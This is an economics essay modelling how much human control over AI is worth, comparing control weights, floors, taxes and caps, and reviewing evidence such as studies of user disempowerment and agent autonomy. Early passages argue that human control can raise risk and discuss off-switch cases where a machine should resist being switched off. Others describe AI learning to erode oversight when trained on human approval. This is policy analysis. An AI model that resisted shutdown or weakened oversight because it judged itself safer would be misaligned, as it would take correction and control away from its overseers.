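If everyone knew that AI was safe and would stay safe, control would be worth nothing in the two-period example, because handing over decisions permanently would give 2, the same as handing them over with the option of taking them back. In the extended version of Jones's model, the hazard would be zero at every level of h, and under log utility the planner would keep increasing AI use long after people had lost all control. Someone who objects to this must think that control is valuable for its own sake, and including that value in the model requires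 a separate term in welfare.

Human control can do harm even before AI is perfectly safe. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that tries to do what is good for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off or let the person decide. If the person always chooses correctly, letting them decide never makes things worse, and the benefit shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain of what is good for them.

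People also make mistakes. Suppose an action is worth 1 if it is good and −3 if it is bad, and a person misjudges the same share of both kinds. If 20% of actions are bad, letting the person decide helps as long as they are wrong less than 43% of the time. If only 1% are bad, that limit falls to 3%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

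Human control can therefore increase risk when AI is safer than people, even if the AI still poses some risk. Suppose the hazard fell from 1% to 0.5% as people lost control, because they made more dangerous mistakes than the AI did. Jones's planner would then choose T = 140, leaving people with no control and a 56% risk of extinction. The result depends heavily on whether human control raises or lowers risk, and that could change as AI improves.

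In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) find a similar pattern on a small scale. They simulate a project that can switch between a person and an AI, where one AI error makes further errors more likely and human checking weakens this effect. In runs that start with the AI in charge, people end up in control 46% of the time. When errors are half as likely to trigger more errors, that share falls to 0.9%.

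Defenders of human control can reply that nobody is close to knowing that AI will stay safe. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) rejects the argument that better alignment will soon make oversight unnecessary, because that would depend on advances nobody has demonstrated. It also warns that training on human ratings can go wrong if the raters can no longer judge the work. The AI could then learn to encourage the conditions that make oversight fail.

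An AI's confidence is also weak evidence, since the same training could have produced both the confidence and the mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when people are fallible, an AI will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want. The specification in *SIGMA* goes further and requires the AI not to undermine human oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning.

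Even a small remaining doubt can justify some spending on control. Preventing a 0.1% chance of extinction is worth about 0.6% of consumption at today's standard of living, and about 1% in a society 55 times as rich. If this were control's only benefit, people should keep it as long as it cost less than that share of consumption.

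## What numbers does each approach need, and can they be measured?

Every way of putting control into Jones's model needs a measure of h and an erosion rate κ, the control lost per year of AI deployment. Beyond that, the approaches need quite different numbers:

| Approach | Other numbers it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Control in welfare | The control weight ω, whether the last bit of control is worth more than the first, and how well consumption makes up for lost control | A few small experiments on ω |
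| Strict priority for control | Only an order of goals, but the usable version also needs a level of h that counts as enough and a rule for small risks | Precedents for the risk rule |
| Control floor | The level of the floor and, under uncertainty, the tolerated chance of falling below it | Safety limits from other industries |
| Control in the hazard rate | How much the risk of extinction rises as h falls | None |

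The welfare and hazard approaches need slightly less data than the table suggests. With steady loss, each year of AI use lowers welfare by ω × κ, so the best T depends only on that product. If one measure of h falls by 0.02 per year of use and another by 0.01, the best T is the same for both as long as ω is twice as large for the second. The same is true of the hazard version. Researchers therefore don't need a perfect scale for h, but when they ask people how bad a loss of control would be, they have to describe the same loss that the erosion data measure.

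### What people pay to decide for themselves

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Participants also estimated their own and their partner's chances of answering correctly, which showed which bet they expected to earn more. To maximize their expected earnings, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

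Under log utility, giving up 8% to 15% of consumption to avoid losing all control means an ω of 0.08 to 0.16. With steady loss at 2% a year, that lowers the best T from 40 to 38 or 39, so Jones could safely ignore control if the quiz result carried over to humanity's future. The quiz result also counts against strict priority, because someone who put control ahead of any amount of money would have bet on themselves every time.

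People may also keep a decision because they expect to decide better, not only because they want to be the one who decides. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) separated these motives in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. Participants could keep a decision or hand it to someone else, and the experimenters found the terms at which each participant was indifferent between the two. They later offered the same participants the odds from each option as plain lotteries, with no decision attached. If a participant now preferred the lottery from handing over, the difference in value between the two lotteries was what they had been paying for the right to decide. The large majority valued that right beyond what it earned them. A planner needs to separate the two motives to avoid counting the benefits of better decisions twice, since those benefits already appear in consumption or in the hazard rate.

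*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), the closest experiment with AI, had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three. An AI advisor suggested offers in one game, an AI coach commented on the player's own offers in another, and an AI delegate could bargain on the player's behalf in a third. All three used the same model, which bargained better than people do. Players preferred the advisor (44%) to the delegate (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total gains. With the advisor or coach, players often edited or ignored good proposals.

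Players may have kept control because they didn't know that the delegate would do better, rather than because they valued control itself. If people turn down an AI because they doubt it would do better, their choice doesn't measure what they would pay to decide for themselves. Owens and colleagues could rule out this explanation because they had asked participants about their beliefs.

Other people would pay to hand over decisions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that the median price people would pay for AI to take over tasks was $8.99 a month for support at work, $5 for managing a household or personal finances, and $2 for mental health and emotional support. Five dollars a month is only 0.15% of a $40,000 income, but a positive ω implies the opposite sign. People who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay anything. ω may well be negative for chores, which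 is another reason to restrict h to high-level decisions.

### From a quiz to a civilisation

We can't infer much from this about what humanity's control is worth, because experiments with bets of similar size don't show whether the value people place on control grows with the stakes. Someone who gives up $1 of a $10 bet to stay in control of it might give up $4,000 of a $40,000 income to stay in control of a year's earnings, or might still give up only $1.

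A participant who bets on their partner also loses very little control, and only briefly. They keep control of the rest of their life and live in a country that people still run. If the last 10% of control is worth far more than the first 10%, we can infer almost nothing about large losses from small ones. Nobody has run an experiment in which the loss was permanent.

The laboratory figure also comes from participants who bet on themselves and depend on nobody else, whereas a citizen has one vote among millions. People might pay nothing for so small a share in humanity's decisions, or they might pay a great deal because their children and everyone else would keep their say too. The laboratory figure could therefore be too high or too low, and I would not use it even as a lower bound.

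A survey could get closer by describing two equally safe futures, one of them richer but with AI systems permanently making every high-level decision, and asking how much richer it would have to be for respondents to find the two equally good. Someone who is indifferent when consumption is doubled has an ω of log 2, or about 0.69. If richer respondents ask for a larger multiple than poorer ones, that favours the additive form of the welfare function with γ above 1. The weakness is that the choice is hypothetical, so respondents give up nothing by answering, and they would be judging a world they can barely imagine.

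Real choices between wealth and control are hard to find. Votes on national independence, where some voters expect to end up poorer, are perhaps the closest example. But people also use those votes to express national identity, and the votes move control between groups of people rather than away from people altogether.

### Signs of lost control in conversations with AI

The largest study of erosion, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at individuals. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The study counts a conversation as disempowering if the conversation makes someone's beliefs less accurate, replaces their own value judgements, or leads them to act against their values. This is a narrower sense of "disempowerment" than a lasting loss of human control.

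A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A screening model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe", and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. Anthropic gives these rates in its summary of the work:

| What the AI may distort | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
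|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1% in software development. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values appeared in 0.018%. Both figures are probably underestimates, since few users return to tell the chatbot that they regret following its advice.

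Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average once users seemed to have acted on the AI's value judgements or scripts, and often regretted it, but users who had adopted false beliefs kept giving high ratings.

This partly supports Oberman's worry that an AI optimised for approval would learn to build reliance. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts to invite disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. They then used a preference model, which stands in for human ratings during training, to select the best answers. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the rest, which suggests that training with such a model would neither worsen nor reduce the problem much on these prompts.

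Moderate and severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. They also became more common within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't explain the whole rise. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

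The study is of little use for estimating κ, because a person who lets an AI write their break-up message loses some control over their own life but does not change humanity's control over war or public budgets. It is more useful for estimating ε, the rate at which people simply follow advice, although it reports a share of conversations, not of decisions.

### What users let AI agents decide

Usage data from AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering, come closer to measuring a decision share. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026, and to attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions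 (how to do it). The human share is 0.65 if planning counts for nine-tenths of the total, and 0.45 if planning and execution count equally.

A typical prompt from an expert set off 12 actions by Claude, compared with about five for a novice, so heavy delegation wasn't a sign of low skill. So far, models in which people delegate because they have lost the skill don't describe these users well.

Changes over time are harder to interpret because indicators of control move in opposite directions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the same agent let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had therefore given up a good deal of control if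 control means approving each step, but they may have kept all of it or even gained some if it means stepping in when something goes wrong.

Agents' longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. On Anthropic's API, 73% of agents' actions seemed to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible.

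The AI's measured autonomy also depends on the product. Anthropic (2026) rated autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5 and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in ordinary chat, mostly because people delegated more when doing the same tasks. The median blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and a single prompt in Claude Code.

Anthropic's workplace may show how human review will change as AI agents do more of the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so the catch rate q probably depends more on those tools than on how diligent employees are.

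Nearly all of these figures come from one company, which sells the AI and used its own models to rate the transcripts. The figures mostly cover software and personal matters, and none covers the high-level decisions that h is supposed to track.

### Turning this into an erosion rate

Even good data on high-level decisions would not be enough to estimate κ, which also requires measuring the amount of AI use, T. T has no natural unit outside the model. In Jones's example, a year's worth of AI use is the amount that makes people about 10% richer, so κ is the control lost for each 10% rise in consumption that AI causes.

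Suppose AI makes people 1% richer, which corresponds to a tenth of a year's worth of use. If κ is 0.02, the human share of high-level decisions should fall by only 0.2 percentage points. With a share of around 95%, researchers would need to sample about 95,000 high-level decisions before and another 95,000 after to detect the drop clearly. No society makes nearly that many. Researchers could instead wait until AI had made people about 10% richer, when the drop would be 2 points and about 950 decisions in each sample would be enough, but a good deal of control might be gone by then.

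A convenient substitute for h can give badly wrong results. Anthropic's *Economic Index* for September 2025 reports that the share of conversations in which users delegated a complete task rose from 27% to 39%. If AI made people 1% richer over the same period, and if delegated chats measured lost control, κ would be 0.12/0.1, or 1.2. This would imply that humanity loses all control before using even one year's worth of AI, although the calculation mostly counts people delegating essays and bits of code.

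### How much risk do regulators accept?

A tolerated probability is a choice, so nobody can measure it, but regulators have made similar choices. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for reactor core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Aviation authorities require each system failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of about 1 in a billion or less per flight hour. They arrived at this limit by allowing 1 in 10 million for all such failures combined and assuming that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind. At the combined limit, an airliner that flew non-stop for a year would have a 0.09% chance of being lost to one of them.

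Suppose again that each year's worth of AI use carries a 0.5% chance of permanent disempowerment:

| Standard applied to AI | Tolerated risk per calendar year | AI use allowed per calendar year | Growth from AI | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor core damage | 0.01% | 1 week's worth | 0.2% | 1% |
| Aircraft systems | 0.09% | 9 weeks' worth | 1.8% | 8% |

The reactor standard would allow almost no growth from AI. The aircraft standard would allow roughly as much growth as the US economy has had historically, but it implies an 8% chance per century that humanity permanently loses control, which few people would accept.

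Both standards cover accidents that leave the rest of the world intact, so a limit for civilisation should presumably be stricter, but it is hard to say by how much. A Dutch guideline for hazardous plants lowers the tolerated frequency in proportion to the square of the number of deaths. It tolerates an accident that kills 10 people once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 people once in 10 million years. For eight billion people, the same formula gives about once in 60 billion trillion years. An asteroid like the one that killed off the dinosaurs arrives far more often, roughly once in 100 million years, so the rule stops being useful long before deaths reach eight billion.

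Regulators also compare new risks with existing ones. One of the Commission's goals is for a nuclear plant to add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. The equivalent limit for AI would be a thousandth of the chance that humanity permanently loses control in some other way, which nobody knows.

The bigger difference is that a planner who borrows a limit from another industry may be unable to tell whether an AI policy meets it. Nuclear engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, and airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year. There is no record of comparable failures for AI. Without other evidence, it would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000.

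### Is control already part of the value of life?

Adding a separate value for control to Jones's model can count control twice. Jones values a year of life at 6 times yearly consumption, based on estimates that come largely from choices such as how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. That extra pay reflects everything workers would lose by dying, including control over their own lives, so the 6 already includes the value they place on that control.

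A modeller who forgets this might add a bonus for control, ωh, to Jones's utility. Today's utility then rises from 6 to 7 at ω = 1, although nobody's life has improved. The alternative is to subtract ω(1 − h), so that the term is zero today and the total stays at 6:

| Utility | Today's value | Best T if AI removes no control | Best T if κ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + log c | 6 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 + log c − (1 − h) | 6 | 40 | 25 |
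| 6 + log c + h | 7 | 30 | 12.5 |

The third column shows the mistake. If AI removes no control, a planner who values control should choose the same T as Jones. With the bonus, the planner stops ten years earlier because the double counting makes extinction look worse than the wage evidence supports. When AI does erode control, the same mistake halves the best T.

With the total fixed at 6, ω only determines how much of it comes from control. At ω = 1, control accounts for 1 and everything else in life for 5. We can't measure this split from wages, because a fatal accident takes away both parts together. Comparing countries might help in principle. If people who have lost all control are worse off by 1, they should value a year of life at 5 times their consumption instead of 6. But free and unfree countries differ in many other ways, and people living under a dictator are still ruled by a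 human, not an AI.

Fixing the total at 6 also leaves out many people's wish for humanity to stay in charge after they are gone. Extinction would end human control, but an accident at work doesn't threaten it, so workers don't ask to be paid for that risk. To the extent that people care about this, today's total should be above 6 when the danger is extinction, and a T below 25 could be right after all. The same applies to everything else people hope for their descendants. This omission comes from how Jones calibrates the loss from extinction, so it would remain even if the model left out control.

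If people say they would pay a lot to keep control because they fear what an uncontrolled AI might do, their answers already include some of the extinction risk. A planner who uses those answers to set ω and also makes the hazard depend on h counts that part of the risk twice.

### Numbers nobody has measured

Nobody has direct evidence on how h affects the risk of extinction. The earlier example assumed that the hazard triples, from 1% to 3% per year of AI use, when people lose all control, but nothing supports that figure over one half or ten times as large. More human control could even raise the risk. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling, which made the accident much worse. Nuclear engineers use simulators and records of past errors to estimate how often operators will prevent or cause an accident. For AI, researchers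 could measure how often people catch planted errors of increasing severity, but estimating extinction risk from those results would still take a large leap.

The recovery rate can matter as much as ω and is almost as poorly known. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. The share that let agents change live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, was 75% in July 2026 and 56% in August. The drop might mean that firms are taking decisions back, but the question mixes current practice with plans, and a 19-point drop in one month could easily come from a different set of respondents.

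There is also no evidence on where a control floor should be, how much more the last bit of control is worth than the first, or whether control has a tipping point. Drills could provide some evidence. For example, a ministry could switch off its AI systems for a week each year and record which decisions its staff could still make and how long each one took. If the staff managed less every year, the ministry would learn something about both erosion and recovery while it still had people who remembered how to do the work.

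## When do the approaches disagree about how fast to deploy AI?

In the running example, a planner with a control weight of ω = 1 and a planner with a control floor of 0.5 both stop after 25 years' worth of AI use. Another year's worth would lower welfare for the planner with the weight, while the planner with the floor would gain from it but the floor doesn't allow it. The two therefore react differently when something about AI changes.

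Each row below changes only what it names and gives the best deployment T:

| Case | No control term | Weight (ω = 1) | Floor (h ≥ 0.5) | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, steady loss | 40 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Growth of 20% instead of 10% | 70 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Extinction risk of 1.5% instead of 1% | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Erosion twice as fast (κ = 0.04) | 40 | 50 | 12.5 | 0 |
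| Growth and erosion both twice as fast | 70 | 75 | 12.5 | 0 |
| γ = 2 instead of log utility | 4.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 0 |

Strict priority sets AI use to zero in every case because any use lowers h. The other planners come closest to agreeing in the last row, where extra consumption soon loses its value and they all choose little AI.

### Why the planner with a weight gives up everything

At 20% growth, each year of AI use adds 0.20 to utility through consumption and subtracts 0.02 through lost control. The gain is so large that the planner who puts weight on control continues until T = 50, when people have no control left. Further use then has no effect on control, so the planner continues to T = 75, with a 53% risk of extinction. This is five years longer than a planner who puts no weight on control would continue, because a society without control has less to lose from extinction.

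The planner with a floor still stops at 25, since faster growth doesn't change how quickly control erodes.

A higher extinction risk has the opposite effect. At a risk of 1.5%, the first year of AI use brings a gain of 0.10 and an expected loss of 0.09 from extinction. Losing control adds 0.02 to the loss, so the planner with a weight never starts. The planner with a floor stops at 6.7 years, when h is still 0.87. The floor adds no caution here because the extinction risk leads the planner to stop before h falls that far.

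The strangest result is that faster erosion leads the planner to use twice as much AI. If each year of use removes 4% of today's control, the first year barely breaks even, and each of the next 24 lowers welfare. By T = 25, welfare has fallen from 6 to 5.84 and all control is gone. After that, consumption keeps growing with no more control to lose, and welfare rises to 6.07 at T = 50. T = 50 is only slightly better than T = 0, however, and with ω at 1.2 the same planner would choose T = 0.

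Giving up control when it gets harder to keep isn't irrational in itself, since people also buy less of other goods when the price rises. But anyone who chose ω = 1 because it led to a moderate policy in the running example would be surprised by this result.

A planner who values control only as a safeguard against extinction reacts more predictably. This planner's choice rises from 10.5 years' worth of AI to 23 if growth is faster, and falls to 2.5 if extinction risk is higher or to 6.3 if control erodes faster.

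The jump to 75 also depends on losing control being equally bad however productive AI is, unlike the damage in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

### Can any weight match the floor?

At 20% growth, no weight ω gives the floor's 25 years. The best T is 70 + 5ω until ω reaches about 10, and then it drops to zero, so it is never between 0 and 70.

At ω = 6, a planner who took small steps would stop at T = 25, where welfare is 6.23, because the next step lowers welfare. But a planner who compared all the options would find a welfare of 7.36 at T = 100.

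The planner's score is expected welfare, as Jones defines it, minus ω times the expected loss of control. The expected loss of control is the chance of survival times 1 − h.

| T | Jones's expected welfare | Expected loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 25 | 8.57 | 0.39 |
| 70 | 9.93 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 9.57 | 0.37 |

On a plot of these points with loss of control on the horizontal axis, the straight line from T = 0 to T = 70 is at 9.08 where the loss is 0.39, above the 8.57 that T = 25 achieves. A weighted score is always highest at one end of a straight line, so for any ω at least one end scores higher than T = 25.

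Engineers who design for several goals at once know this problem well. In MIT lecture notes, de Weck and Willcox warn that weighted sums miss every option on a part of the trade-off curve that bends inward, whatever the weights. The usual remedy, as *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) explains, is to maximise one goal and put limits on the others. A control floor applies this remedy by setting a minimum level of control.

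In the table, T = 100 beats T = 25 on both counts, even though it takes away all control. Its expected loss of control is lower only because humanity is 63% likely to be extinct, and extinction doesn't count as a loss of control. If the planner counts it as a complete loss, ω = 3.6 does make T = 25 the best choice, though it beats T = 70 by only 0.04. So the result that no weight can match the floor at 20% growth depends on not counting extinction as a loss of control.

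A stronger example is the case where the loss of control slows over time. A floor of 0.5 on control then allows 13.9 years of deployment. No constant weight on control leads to 13.9 years, even at 10% growth, whether or not extinction counts as a loss of control. Because most of the control is lost early, a planner who puts a weight on control prefers to deploy either very little or a great deal.

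### What depends on timing and on a linear value of control

In Jones's model, all growth and risk arrive at once, so a planner can skip the bad stretch in the erosion example.

Suppose instead that society uses one year's worth of AI per calendar year, with consumption, control and extinction risk changing along the way. The rule for when to stop stays the same, but people now have to wait for the later gains. If control erodes twice as fast, welfare falls for 25 years before it starts to recover. At a 3% discount rate, the later gains don't make up for the earlier losses, and the planner with ω = 1 chooses T = 0 instead of T = 50. At 2%, the two choices of T give almost exactly equal welfare.

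Timing makes no difference to the 75 years at 20% growth, because every year of use brings benefits from the start. It doesn't help find a matching weight either. At ω = 6, the planner still prefers T = 100 to T = 25, even at a 5% discount rate.

The linear value of control matters more. If utility contains ω·log h instead, losing the last of people's control is infinitely bad. With ω = 1, this gives:

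| Case | Linear value of control | Log value of control |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 25 | 15 |
| Growth of 20% | 75 | 37 |
| Extinction risk of 1.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Erosion twice as fast | 50 | 0 |

With the log version, the planner never gives up all control, and faster erosion leads to less AI. A weight can also match the floor's 25 years at either growth rate, but it has to be 0.45 at 10% growth and 2.7 at 20%. Someone who wants to stay at 25 years therefore still has to know how fast AI will make the economy grow in order to choose the weight, while the floor doesn't require that forecast.

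### A charge or a cap?

A weight on human control corresponds to a policy of charging for delegation to AI, and a floor on control corresponds to a cap on delegation. Under a charge, companies and government agencies would pay according to how much control their use of AI removes, and could delegate as much as they liked at that price. A cap would limit the total amount of delegation.

A government with full information can often use either a charge on lost control or a limit to get the same result. In the running example, a charge of 0.58 units of expected welfare per unit of h lost leads to T = 25, as does a floor of 0.5 on h. But if the government sets this charge expecting 10% growth and AI delivers 20%, delegation becomes so profitable that people pay the charge, go to T = 70 and lose all control. A cap would have kept T at 25, although expected welfare as Jones defines it would then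 be 8.57 instead of 9.93. Whether the cap is better than the charge in this case depends on how bad it is to lose control.

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the general answer in 1974. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, supposes that companies know what regulation costs them and the regulator doesn't. Let b be how quickly the gain from another year of AI use falls as use rises, d how quickly the harm from another year rises, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about the gain. Applied to AI use, the advantage of a charge over a cap is

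σ²(b − d) / (2b²).

A charge does better than a cap if b is larger than d, and worse if b is smaller. If σ² is zero, they do equally well.

Suppose b is 1 and the true gain is 5 higher or 5 lower than the regulator thinks, with equal probability. Under a charge, companies then use AI for 5 years more or less than planned. If each year of use does the same harm (d = 0), the charge does better than the cap by 12.5. If the harm from another year rises by 3 with every year of use (d = 3), using AI for 5 extra years adds far more harm than stopping 5 years early avoids, and the cap does better by 25.

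A charge suits a linear control weight, where every unit of h matters equally, while a cap suits control with a threshold. Weitzman's example of a threshold is a river that becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution. Around that level, experimenting with prices isn't worthwhile.

He adds that the cap looks better if the gains and the harms tend to be high together, which matters a lot for AI. An unexpectedly capable AI would make delegation more profitable and might also erode control faster, in which case a charge would allow the most delegation just when delegation did the most harm. In the example, the charge is better than the cap by 10 when d is 0.2. But if the harm per year is also 5 higher whenever the gain is 5 higher, the cap is better by 15.

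The case for a charge is also stronger when there are many companies. If a thousand companies had independent reasons to delegate more or less than expected, their deviations would largely cancel out, and a charge would let those with the most to gain use the most AI. This argument supports charges for many kinds of pollution, but it is weaker for AI because companies that rely on the same few models would all delegate more when those models improved.

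Permanent harm may not be enough by itself to justify a cap. Baldursson (2004), in a paper on emission taxes and quotas, finds that irreversibility alone makes little difference to the choice between them. Quotas are favoured when damage rises without limit beyond a critical level.

### Reasons outside Weitzman's formula

A charge must be based on something measurable. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) discusses taxes on data centres' electricity and water use, which utilities already record, but it is hard to separate AI's use from that of other computing. Human control is much harder to measure, since a data centre's electricity bill is the same whether its AI plans a national budget or draws cartoons. Faivre and Cen also doubt that taxes suit harms to people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Taking away people's say in government looks more like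 those harms than like the use of electricity or water.

Taxes have a practical advantage in the United States because Congress can pass them with a simple majority, while other AI laws would need more votes. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state which redistributes AI wealth gains leverage over citizens who depend on its payments. A tax on delegation to AI could therefore protect human control in companies while weakening it in politics, depending on how the government used the revenue.

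Kulveit and colleagues list limits on AI autonomy and progressive taxes on AI revenue as policies, and expect both to be stopgaps. The incentive to get around a rule grows with the value lost by following it. This is a serious problem for a floor on human control, because its shadow price rises sixfold when growth doubles.

A charge also assumes that companies judge the risks correctly. According to Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), a tax equal to the expected harm fails when developers have different beliefs about the risks and the regulator can't see those beliefs. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a system can be released to the public immediately or must go through a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator either releases the system or withdraws it.

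Regulators may not know which users do the most harm, either. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026) finds that if the regulator knows the average harm per unit of use but not who causes it, the policy with the best worst case is a ceiling on each user's consumption. A tax mainly discourages people who don't care much about the product, so it achieves little if the keenest users are the harmful ones. If the regulator knows that the keenest users do less harm than others, the same reasoning favours a uniform tax. The organisations keenest to delegate to AI might well be armies and security services, which is an argument for ceilings.

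### When nobody knows where the floor should be

The case for a cap is strongest when people know where the threshold is. Suppose control collapses to zero if h falls below some level, and people know only a range for that level, with every value in it equally likely. With steady loss, the planners choose:

| Where control collapses | Weight (ω = 1) | Cap with no chance of collapse | Cap with up to a 10% chance |
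|---|---|---|---|
| At 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 50 | 0 | 5 |

When planners know roughly where the danger is, they all stop near the safe end of the range. The approaches disagree completely when planners have no idea where it is, because each early year of use then carries a 2% chance of collapse and there is no safe stretch to stop in. The planner who puts a weight on control concludes that control will probably be lost anyway and chooses consumption. This is another near tie, since ω = 1.2 would give T = 0. The planner with a cap must set an acceptable chance of collapse, and doesn't deploy AI at all if that chance is zero.

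Giving strict priority to avoiding collapse leads to the same deployment speed as a cap that allows no chance of collapse, provided that some speed meets the cap. If every speed carries some risk, the cap rules them all out, while strict priority still gives an answer.

In *Climate Change Catastrophes*, Pizer (2003) uses a version of Nordhaus's climate model to test how much a threshold matters. When damage rises gently with temperature, the best carbon tax is worth $138 billion and the best limit on emissions only $20 billion. When warming beyond 3°C is catastrophic, the limit is worth about $600 billion more than the tax, but both are worth over $34 trillion, so adopting either policy matters far more than choosing between them. Across all his cases, limits are never worth over 10% more than taxes.

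If the catastrophe might start anywhere between −3 and 9°C, the expected damage rises smoothly again, which weakens the case for a limit. Pizer also argues that limits work poorly because they apply to emissions, while the threshold is in temperature, and nobody knows exactly how emissions affect temperature. A cap on AI use has the same weakness. With a floor of 0.5 on control, a government that expected κ to be 0.02 would allow 25 years' worth of AI use, but if κ turned out to be 0.04, that much use would leave people with no control.

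Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, is more favourable to limits. Weitzman and Pizer assign probabilities to the unknowns, whereas Hill assumes the evidence supports only a range of possible costs and judges each policy by its worst case. By that standard, the best limit always does at least as well as the best tax. It does strictly better if nobody knows how steeply costs rise, which describes our ignorance about AI fairly well. However, the worst case depends on which outcomes one is willing to consider. In the last row of the table, judging by the worst case means never using AI at all.

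### Combining a weight and a floor

A planner can combine a weight on control, used while control is plentiful, with a floor to stop it from falling too low. With a weight of ω = 1 and a floor of 0.5, the best T is 25 in the running example. It stays at 25 when growth is 20%, because the floor prevents a jump to 75. When the extinction risk is 1.5%, the weight keeps the best T at zero.

With erosion twice as fast, combining the weight and the floor also gives zero years of AI use, although the weight alone gives 50 and the floor alone gives 12.5. The planner with only a weight chose 50 years only because the gains after losing all control made up for the loss. The floor rules out those later years, and stopping at 12.5 years scores 5.96, slightly less than using no AI. So a combined rule can be more cautious than either of its parts. That seems right in this case, because the early years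 of use aren't worth the loss of control without the later gains.

With a lower floor, the planner's choice depends more on the weight. If the floor is 0.25, the planner still chooses 25 in the running example but chooses 37.5 at 20% growth.

Another hybrid is a floor with a buy-out price, which lets society go below the floor if the gains are large enough. Climate economists have proposed this for emission limits, to limit costs. For control, the danger is that an automatic exemption at a fixed price, unlike a review of the floor, could remove the floor altogether. At 20% growth with a floor of 0.5, a price of 3 units of expected welfare per unit of h would raise T only from 25 to about 30, but at a price of 2 the planner would give up all the remaining control and raise T to 70.

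Weitzman briefly mentions a two-tier price, which would be safer. For AI, this would mean a moderate charge while h is above the floor and a prohibitive one below it. Companies could choose how to use AI in the safe range, and the government wouldn't have to forecast growth to protect the floor.

Governments can also combine the two across sectors. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt AI too early because they ignore part of the damage it might do. A tax on use can correct this. If a company ignores possible yearly damage equal to its whole output, the right tax under their example numbers and 2.6% growth starts at 36% of its output and falls to about 9% after 30 years without a disaster.

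A uniform tax delays adoption, but it can't change which sectors adopt AI first. If the most harmful uses are also the most profitable, they will still be adopted first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider temporarily banning AI in the sectors where it could do the most damage and letting other sectors choose whether to adopt it. They find that combining this ban with a uniform tax works better than either alone. For human control, that could mean keeping AI from making decisions about war and constitutions until people know they can reverse those decisions, while taxing delegation elsewhere.
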